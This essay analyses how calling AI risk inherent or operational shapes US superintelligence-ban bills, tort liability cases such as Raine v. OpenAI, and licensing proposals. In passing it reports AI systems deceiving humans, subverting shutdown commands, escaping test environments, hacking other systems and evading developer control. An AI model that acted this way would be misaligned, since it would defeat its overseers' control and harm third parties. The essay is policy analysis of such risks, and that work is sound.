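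The word "match" made the summary's definition of superintelligence surprisingly broad. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Greg Brockman said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly equals human reasoning. Such a system would arguably have counted as superintelligence under the summary's wording. According to Stan, the text released on 23 September requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or to be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

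The released bill covers more than that definition. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, counts six such traits in the bill, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Yet the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading labs already have, and objects that it bans them for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done.

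If the sponsors described today's models correctly, the conclusion about existing systems is hard to avoid. The objection to acting before any harm occurs is weaker. Governments forbid private citizens to hold nuclear weapons without waiting for someone to use one, because the danger lies in what a weapon can do. Sanders and Casar make the same comparison, describing their penalties as similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

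So far the bill relies on the inherent label, but its criminal penalties depend partly on fault because they cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness ordinarily means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A developer that took every reasonable precaution and was surprised by what its model had learned would presumably not be reckless, although it would still have to stop using the model.

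The sponsors also want the new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. According to their press release, the bill would ban systems with certain abilities, including subverting shutdown commands. The two provisions are consistent if a developer can make a banned system legal by removing the ability, in which case the sponsors are treating the hazard as something engineers can repair. A lab could probably train a model to accept shutdown commands more reliably, but it would struggle to remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without also making it a worse programmer. The agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, with no option of repair.

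Other advanced AI would face only a pause. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan reports, defines these systems as ones trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times MIRI's cap. The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. A government could shorten the pause by hiring quickly or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

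Sanders and Casar also mix the two labels. They wrote of "machines humans cannot control", and in the same press release accused companies of racing ahead "without proper safety precautions". Casar complained that AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", a comparison that fits an operational risk better than an inherent one, since inspectors can make a food truck safe. The sponsors also cited past statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause development if they could not make the technology safe, and said the bill would hold the companies to those commitments.

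The mixture can be consistent, since someone can believe both that superintelligence is too dangerous to build and that today's models mainly need better rules. It also lets the sponsors appeal both to people who fear the technology and to people who distrust the companies. The difficulty is that the bill applies its harshest remedy to systems with precursor traits, which seem to belong in the milder category. Casar sounded less absolute in November, when he proposed a "skinny bill" to stop AI systems from improving themselves unchecked "until we have better control on the situation".

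Some of the bill's supporters inside AI companies likewise do not describe the danger as certain or permanent. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", which resembles the roll of the dice that Amodei rejected. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, thought the present path would most likely end in existential catastrophe and wanted a ban "for the foreseeable future".

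The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would have the government evaluate models and let it block dangerous ones, but none would ban superintelligence outright.

### What would end each halt

| Text | Label it mainly rests on | Condition for lifting the halt |
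|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Operational, with a race that makes care harder | At least six months; shared safety protocols were the purpose, but not an explicit condition |
| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Neither: the danger is unsolved | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| MIRI treaty proposal, 2025 | Inherent in present methods | AI development can proceed without the risks; no date |
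| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Operational: the government has not set rules | Laws that meet the bill's conditions, one of which expressly ends the halt |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: superintelligence | Inherent | None; Congress would have to repeal the ban |
| The same bill: systems with a precursor trait | Both | None for the ban, but a developer could apparently make a system legal by removing the trait |
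| The same bill: other advanced AI | Operational | The new department has a full staff and clear rules; companies then need a charter |

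## What the labels do in liability law

The proposed halts would apply before any injury, whereas a liability case begins after one, with a claim for compensation. Calling a risk inherent makes strict liability more likely under some legal doctrines, but is the defendant's best available defence under others. The common account, that a company facing such a claim should call the hazard operational, can therefore be wrong in court.

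Most American liability law comes from the states, and their ordinary rule for accidents is negligence, which requires people to behave reasonably. Open Casebook's *Negligence* calls this standard "deceptively simple-sounding". The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused them real harm in a sufficiently direct way. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand treated reasonableness as a rough calculation, in which a defendant should have taken a precaution if it cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

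In the worked example, care costs 30 and prevents expected harm of 180, so a company that skips it is negligent. A company that takes care and has an accident anyway owes nothing. A company that calls a risk inherent is therefore offering a defence to negligence, while one that calls it operational can come close to admitting negligence. If a customer had sued Amazon over the Kiro outage, the company's phrase "misconfigured access controls" would have helped the customer's lawyers.

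### Indiana Harbor Belt and the limits of care

Strict liability works the other way round. American courts impose it on "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting with dynamite is the standard example. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by a body of judges, lawyers and academics, gives six factors for courts to weigh in its section 520:

1. The activity carries a high degree of risk to other people or their property.
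2. The resulting harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not a matter of common usage.
5. The activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens.
6. Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The third factor is the legal version of the inherent label. The best-known case to test it began in January 1979, when American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid used to make plastics, into a tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The railway company that ran the yard spent $981,022.75 on the cleanup, according to the trial court's ruling in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (N.D. Ill. 1987). It sued the manufacturer for both negligence and strict liability.

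The trial judge ruled for the railway on strict liability, but asked why it had not argued negligence as well. A likely reason is that several companies had handled the tank car, and under strict liability the railway would not have to prove which of them was careless. The railway therefore needed the danger to be inherent, while the manufacturer's defence depended on showing that it was avoidable. On appeal, trade associations for chemicals, fertiliser, plastics and petroleum also filed briefs, presumably because their members shipped dangerous goods too.

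The appeal court reversed the ruling. Posner (1990), in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*, began with a New York case, *Guille v. Swan* (1822), about a balloonist who landed in a stranger's vegetable garden and drew a crowd that trampled the plants. Nobody could steer a balloon reliably, so more care would have done little good. But the balloonist could have gone up somewhere else or stayed on the ground. Posner argued that strict liability is useful in such cases because it gives people a reason to move a dangerous activity, do less of it or give it up. Under negligence, a careful balloonist pays nothing for the damage, so he has no such reason.

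Posner saw no need for strict liability where care prevents accidents. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a properly maintained tank car, so someone's carelessness had caused the leak. The railway argued that strict liability would encourage manufacturers to route dangerous chemicals away from cities. Posner answered that shippers have little choice of route because the hubs of the American rail network are in cities. The railway could still try to prove negligence.

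Sykes (2007) questions Posner's reading of the six factors but calls the outcome "a sensible one", in keeping with American courts' resistance to expanding strict liability. But Posner's reasoning depends on courts being able to find out who was careless. In an AI case, the evidence may be in the developer's logs and training records. An injured person can demand these records but needs money and expert help to understand them.

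Posner also held that activities, not substances, are abnormally dangerous. Acrylonitrile is always toxic, but the court had to judge the activity of carrying it by rail. Someone suing an AI company would likewise have to say which activity was abnormally dangerous. If the activity was letting an agent work on a live system with loose permissions, the hazard looks avoidable and Posner would leave it to negligence. If it was training a highly capable model by methods that nobody fully understands, the case for strict liability is stronger.

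A court applying the third factor asks what reasonable care could have achieved at the time, so it makes little difference whether a danger is permanent or merely unsolved. Developers who call a risk "unsolved" therefore give up much of the protection they would get from calling it "operational". A claimant could quote Pachocki's doubts about monitoring in support of strict liability, and Anthropic could answer with Amodei's view that the right choices make the risks very small. That answer would raise the question of whether Anthropic had made the right choices.

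### Where "inherent" protects the defendant

Manufacturers face a separate kind of strict liability. Under section 402A of the same Restatement, a seller pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if the seller took all possible care. But comment k to that section makes an exception for products that are "unavoidably unsafe", meaning that nobody yet knows how to make them safe for their ordinary use. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have severe side effects but was worth using because untreated rabies is almost always fatal. A seller who prepares such a product properly and gives adequate warnings is not strictly liable for the harm it does.

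Courts have applied comment k mostly to medicines, vaccines and medical devices, and a developer would struggle to extend it to a web browser. The product's benefit has to justify its danger, and few people need a shopping agent as much as someone exposed to rabies needs a vaccine. OpenAI would also have trouble arguing that false answers are unavoidable, because it has said in published research that they are not.

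With vaccines, too, people can call a risk unavoidable and still compensate the injured. In 1986 Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers and set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate the injured without driving the makers out of business. Claimants don't have to show that anyone was careless.

A defendant can also argue that no safer design existed. In many states, a claimant alleging a design defect must point to a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger, so the claim usually fails if every known design has the same flaw. The law is less favorable to manufacturers in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters. Once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

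Finally, people who choose to take part in an activity generally cannot sue over the risks inherent in it. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by a woman injured in a friendly game of touch football. The court used skiing to illustrate the limit of the rule. A resort need not flatten the bumps on a slope, but it must keep its tow ropes in working order. A developer might similarly argue that everyone who uses a chatbot knows it makes mistakes. That argument would fail against a stranger whose computer an AI agent had broken into, because the stranger never agreed to use the agent.

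All these defences are weaker if the company kept quiet about the danger. A seller who knows of a danger that customers would not notice ordinarily has to warn them, and the warning matters more when the danger is harder to remove. OpenAI said publicly that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved, which gave it some protection against a claim that it had hidden the problem but also made it hard to deny that it knew.

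| Legal question | Effect of "inherent" | Effect of "operational" |
|---|---|---|
| Was the defendant negligent? | Helps the defendant: care would not have prevented the harm | Hurts whoever failed to take care |
| Was the activity abnormally dangerous? | Hurts: it supports strict liability | Helps: negligence is usually enough |
| Was the product unavoidably unsafe? | Helps, if the product is valuable, properly made and carries a warning | Rules out the exception |
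| Was there a safer design? | Helps, especially where the claimant must produce one | Hurts: the repair may itself be the safer design |
| Did the injured person accept the risk? | Helps against willing participants, but not against strangers | Hurts, if the defendant added to the ordinary risk |
| Did the defendant give enough warning? | Hurts a defendant who knew and said nothing | Depends on whether users could have avoided the harm |

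### What each rule does to a company's choices

In the worked example, the choice between negligence and strict liability can determine whether the company continues. Suppose the irreducible risk, *f*, is 6 percent, the company collects the whole benefit of 100, and strangers suffer all the harm. Under negligence, a careful company makes 70 and carries on, while society as a whole loses 50. Strict liability would add the strangers' expected harm of 120 to the company's costs, turning its gain of 70 into a loss of 50, so a company that wants to make money would stop.

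The activity ends, as it would under a prohibition, even though no court has banned it. If *f* later fell to 1 percent, the careful company would expect to pay only 20 and could start again without waiting for a legislature to lift a ban. It would also have a reason to look for ways to lower *f*, since it would keep the savings.

This assumes that the company can pay. Suppose *f* is 1 percent, the avoidable risk is another 9 percent, and the company's assets are worth 300. After an accident that costs 2,000, the victims can collect at most 300, and the company goes bankrupt. Under strict liability its sums look like this:

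| | Cost of care | Expected payment to victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With care | 30 | 1% of 300 = 3 | 33 |
| Without care | 0 | 10% of 300 = 30 | 30 |

Skipping care is cheaper for the company by 3, although it turns an activity worth 50 to society into one that loses 100. The company would need assets of more than about 333 before care paid for itself. (Negligence does very slightly better here. A careful company would owe nothing, so both choices would cost it 30.)

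A legislature can close the gap by making companies insure against the full 2,000. If premiums matched the expected cost, a careful company would pay 20 and a careless one 200. Including the 30 it spends on care, the careful company would pay 50 in total, compared with 200 for the careless one. But the insurer has to be able to tell the two companies apart, and it has few past AI accidents on which to base premiums. Premiums would also burden small labs most, which brings back the worry about regulatory capture.

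### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the fullest argument for treating advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers. The law makes such people pay for the damage because these activities are uncommon and create large risks "even if those undertaking them are careful". *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an earlier summary of the proposal, criticizes present law for requiring injured people to prove negligence, which they may be unable to do when a model has done something its own makers cannot explain.

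The argument relies on the inherent label, but its conclusion is that companies should pay, which leaves them free to continue. Weil prefers payment because training and deploying advanced models puts other people at risk, and liability makes developers count those people's losses as their own. Strict liability leaves the developer, rather than a regulator, to work out which precautions are worth taking, and the developer knows the system better.

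One objection concerns the fourth factor, common usage. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which supports Weil. But more than a billion people use AI, and a later edition of the Restatement treats transmitting electricity as common, although few companies do it, because power lines are everywhere and everyone benefits. A developer would certainly make the same argument about AI. The counterargument is that testing a more powerful model in private is much less familiar than running a chatbot.

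A second objection is that developers rarely collect the whole benefit of what they make. If *f* is 3 percent in the worked example, society gains 100 − 30 − 60 = 10 from the project with care. But if the company earns only 80 and its customers enjoy the other 20, it makes 80 − 30 − 60 = −10 under strict liability and abandons the project, even though society would gain from it. The objection grows stronger the more useful AI is to people who don't pay for it. The public could in principle subsidise such work, though that would be hard to justify to voters just after an accident.

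Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung accept that liability has a part to play but consider it secondary, a "gap-filler" until governments can regulate properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals with the central problem directly and should come first. Weil has also said that most objections to the plan come from people who doubt that AI could be catastrophic or that the plan is politically possible. But these three critics take the danger seriously, as Weil does, and disagree about how much courts can do about it. Courts act slowly, and judges and juries would have to learn a difficult subject afresh in each case. Those are good reasons to have regulators too, but they don't show that negligence is the better rule for the cases courts do hear.

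### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The leading American cases so far concern ordinary chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges both strict product liability and negligence over the product's design and a failure to warn. Because they pleaded both, the parents can still win if a jury finds the product defective but is not persuaded that anyone was careless.

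The parents argue that the death was preventable. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If a jury accepts this, the company will find it hard to argue that no safer design existed.

OpenAI also treated the death as preventable, but held that other people could have prevented it. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) quotes the company's court filing, which attributed the harm to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company pointed to its terms of use, which forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. It also denied that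 ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years beforehand and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

California law weakens the misuse defence, because it generally holds a manufacturer responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, and a company that forbids a use in its terms has evidently thought of it. The referrals help OpenAI more, because they show it had taken some precautions. The parents can reply that a system able to recognise the danger so often could also have ended the conversation. Causation may be the hardest point for them, since a jury would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in their son's life.

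OpenAI has used a different defence against plaintiffs who never used its product. A woman sued in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. The company's account of its own part resembles Stone's story of an accident.

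The claimants' lawyers also vary the label from case to case. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, also helped to sue Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, and Google over the death of another teenager. After a judge let that case go ahead, the group said it had adequately alleged that Google knew of "the harms inherent to the social chatbot product". Here "inherent" makes Google look worse, because it implies that the company helped to launch a product whose dangers it understood. In the Raines' case, the group stresses a safeguard that OpenAI could have switched on. Both arguments may be correct, and each suits what the claimants had to prove.

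*Raine* has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and pause them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that three of the five people who died in the cases described in the claimants' motion were adults. OpenAI therefore cannot rely on the parental consent rule against those three people's families. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the claimants' lead lawyers in August, so a ruling on OpenAI's liability was probably a long way off.

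### Bills that would change the rules

Several bills would settle some of these questions without waiting for the courts. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems. Private individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. In a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors say they are "holding companies accountable for their choices". They use the operational label here to support more lawsuits rather than self-governance.

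Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under the bill, if a developer is insolvent or beyond a court's reach, a deployer, meaning a business that uses or offers the system, may be liable in its place. The deployer could then ask the developer to repay its share, though an insolvent developer would have little to give. Businesses would therefore probably avoid developers with thin finances or poor safety records. The bill would also cancel contract terms that waive people's rights. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that people could sue over harm that happened before the bill became law, though this provision cannot make anyone more careful.

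The Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the calls for a halt, published two model bills for state legislators in July 2026. One bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, to give them "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". In the other (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the institute would treat such models as products and argues that developers have too little reason to avoid "preventable and foreseeable harms". The institute therefore gave legislators an argument for each label in the same month, and even its argument for strict liability depends on developers being able to make models safer. The product bill would not treat the developer as the manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered the model. That exception would matter a great deal to open-weight developers, who could argue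 that whoever removed the safeguards had altered the model.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are preparing the SAFE AI Act. When they released an outline on 19 November 2026, Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations and complained that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties go to the government, so on their own they would not compensate a company whose systems a model had hacked. The fuller discussion draft, which Hashim and colleagues compared with two rival bills on safety testing, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

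The word "unintended" makes most of the argument about labels irrelevant. A developer would have to pay whether the model acted because of a faulty setting or because of something it learned in training, and blaming a "rogue" agent would come close to admitting the claim. The victims would be third parties, so the developer could not say they had accepted the risk by using the product. How far this would change the law depends on whether a developer could still defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care. If it could, the clause would only make negligence claims easier to win. Otherwise, the clause would impose strict liability, and the developer would bear the irreducible risk. The clause is also narrow. If a criminal uses a model to write a virus, the model may be doing what its user intended, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

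Other proposals stay closer to fault-based liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, the central idea of negligence, and override state AI laws. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

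The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would move in the opposite direction. The bill would shield a developer from liability for certain critical harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company that had published both documents could then negligently cause a disaster and owe nothing. This would protect developers from the consequences of both labels. It is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument that labs will train safely because they face significant liability.

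### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

Liability works by making a company expect to pay. After an accident that killed everyone, there would be no claimants, no court and no company, so the expected payment is zero however likely the accident is. In the worked example, strict liability stopped the company at an *f* of 6 percent because it expected to pay 120. If the harm were extinction, liability would give the company no reason even to spend 30 on care. Its directors would still want to survive, but they might judge the risk to be smaller than other people do. Compulsory insurance would not help either, since no insurer would survive to pay.

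Weil has tried to solve this problem with punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. The company would pay for the catastrophe in advance, whenever the same kind of conduct causes a smaller accident. Suppose a shortcut in testing creates a 10 percent chance of an accident costing 100, which the company can afford, and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing 50,000, which nobody could pay for. The expected cost of the catastrophe is 50. If a court adds 500 to the award each time the small accident happens, the company expects to pay an extra 10 percent of 500, which is also 50.

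The calculation requires a court to put numbers on an event that has never happened and, for extinction, to put a figure on the loss of everyone. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the ordinary compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in this example is five times the compensation, but it would be fifty times if the catastrophe were ten times worse. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A developer would surely cite that ruling against an award for endangering all of humanity.

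Weil also warns that companies might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. The public would then lose its early warnings, and courts would have no chance to award damages for the larger risk. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also tend to prevent the large one. An accident caused by a misconfigured permission might fail that test, because fixing the permission may do nothing about what a much more capable model would attempt.

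The scheme also depends on a smaller accident happening before any catastrophe. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, no earlier case would reach a court. The original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), acknowledges that liability after the event has limits and considers which other policies could fill the gaps.

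## What the labels do in arguments over licensing

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent an accident too large for anyone to pay for, so a government worried about such accidents has to act before they happen. Licensing lets it do so without ending the activity. People who support licensing usually believe both that a hazard is serious enough to require a check before release and that developers can control the hazard well enough to pass. Someone who thought the hazard was serious but not controllable might want a ban, and someone who thought it was controllable but not that serious might leave it to the companies.

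### Aircraft now, nuclear materials later

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding regulation of the most capable models. Until then, Anthropic had supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He had since become convinced that the risks had arrived because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

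Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people "if designed or operated poorly". This is the operational label, since he blamed bad design and operation. Yet he used it to argue for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks.

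Amodei's three comparisons involve different rules. An American drug company must show the regulator that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate for each design. A carmaker certifies its own vehicles against federal standards without waiting for approval. A developer could therefore agree to "regulation like cars" and still reject licensing. Amodei named the FAA, so he evidently meant something stricter than the rules for cars, but even the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a congressional inquiry blamed the FAA's weak oversight as well as Boeing.

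Amodei added that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole. He said they might then need more aggressive regulation, but did not describe it. This comparison is closer to the inherent label, because good design does not make plutonium harmless. But governments license hospitals and power companies to hold nuclear materials, so the comparison supports a very strict licence about as well as a ban. In June Amodei did not want to "get ahead of ourselves", but by September he was proposing limits on the rate of progress, which went beyond anything in his June list.

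The essay applies the inherent label more directly to unemployment. Amodei wrote that lasting job losses "may be an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. His remedies were wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and perhaps a universal basic income. The kind of licence he proposed would not help, since a model could pass all four safety tests and still put people out of work.

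In October Anthropic asked Congress for much narrower government powers than an aviation regulator has. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft that the company had shown to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

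According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model's release, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from allowing the release.

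Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft maker has to show that its own design is safe. The company said the draft represented proposals it had been making since June. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won out, but also that the draft reflected its experience as the target of a "capricious executive branch". The second explanation, which is compatible with Anthropic sincerely wanting licensing, has some support. The Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model in June, and Amodei's essay had asked for protection against political favouritism.

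### Sacks's "DMV for AI" and Hassabis's standards body

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked any such agency in August. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he compared it to the departments of motor vehicles, the state driver-licensing offices notorious for long waits. Sacks predicted queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He also wrote that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize".

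Like Zuckerberg, Sacks did see a danger in AI, which he located in concentrated control. His complaint about queues applies under either label, because a delay does the same harm whatever caused the hazard, but it does depend on the length of the delay. As CyberScoop reported, Sacks and the industry lobbied against an early version of an executive order that would have given the government access to new models for 90 days. The revised order reduced this to at most 30 days, leaving testers no more than a third of the original time. Sacks called the changes "a game changer" because labs could comply without postponing releases. He could evidently accept some checking if it was quick.

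Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. But a labelling rule does not delay a release, so Sacks could still be right about approvals. American policy moved away from his position anyway. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

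Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body might avoid the slow government office that Sacks dislikes. Industry would probably have to fund the body, which raises the question of whether companies should pay their own examiners. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, but they cannot choose a more lenient regulator. Letting companies choose their examiners seems more dangerous than requiring them to pay for the examination.

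A single standards body would therefore be safer than the market in Anthropic's draft, which would let evaluators certify themselves and let labs pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expected those evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, argues that with only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The government testers would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

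### Models or uses

Legislators also have to decide whether to license the model, on the view that its abilities make it dangerous, or particular uses of it, such as sorting job applications. Attributing the danger to how the model is used is a form of the operational label, because it implies that the model is safe until someone applies it badly.

OpenAI made this argument while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. TIME reported in 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 in which it wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It conceded that people could put the model to high-risk uses. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the distinction, since a high-risk classification would have placed heavy duties on the company. The claim was also reasonable, because GPT-3 was a weak model by today's standards.

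Less than a year later, in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also notes that the company openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. The two positions are compatible if GPT-3 was below the level Altman had in mind. But the European rules were about to apply to a product OpenAI was already selling, while the American licence had only been proposed.

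The EU ended up regulating both models and uses. The AI Act bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, including helping to decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan. A hiring tool counts as high-risk even if the model behind it is small.

The Act has a separate tier for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, though the developer can argue that the model is an exception. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before release, but the Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model afterwards.

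The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to start that month, but the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys. On that timetable, the EU will enforce its rules for models well before most of its rules for uses.

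California's governor, Gavin Newsom, favoured regulating uses of AI when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It did not require a licence, since no official had to approve a release. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

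Newsom took the danger seriously, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His point about small models is good, but it supports covering more models, not regulating uses. Rules for uses work badly against criminals, who will not report that they are using a chatbot to design a weapon. Such rules would also miss a model that escaped during testing, because no customer would be using it yet.

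The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several states shifted from liability towards transparency after the veto. In 2025 Newsom signed one of the resulting bills, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 selects models by the computing power used to train them, so he was willing to regulate models by size when the duties were lighter. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

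### Three federal proposals

Federal legislators have been more willing to consider approval. A September 2025 Senate bill would have kept advanced systems out of interstate commerce until they met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would have examined each system's training data and weights and tried to break the system.

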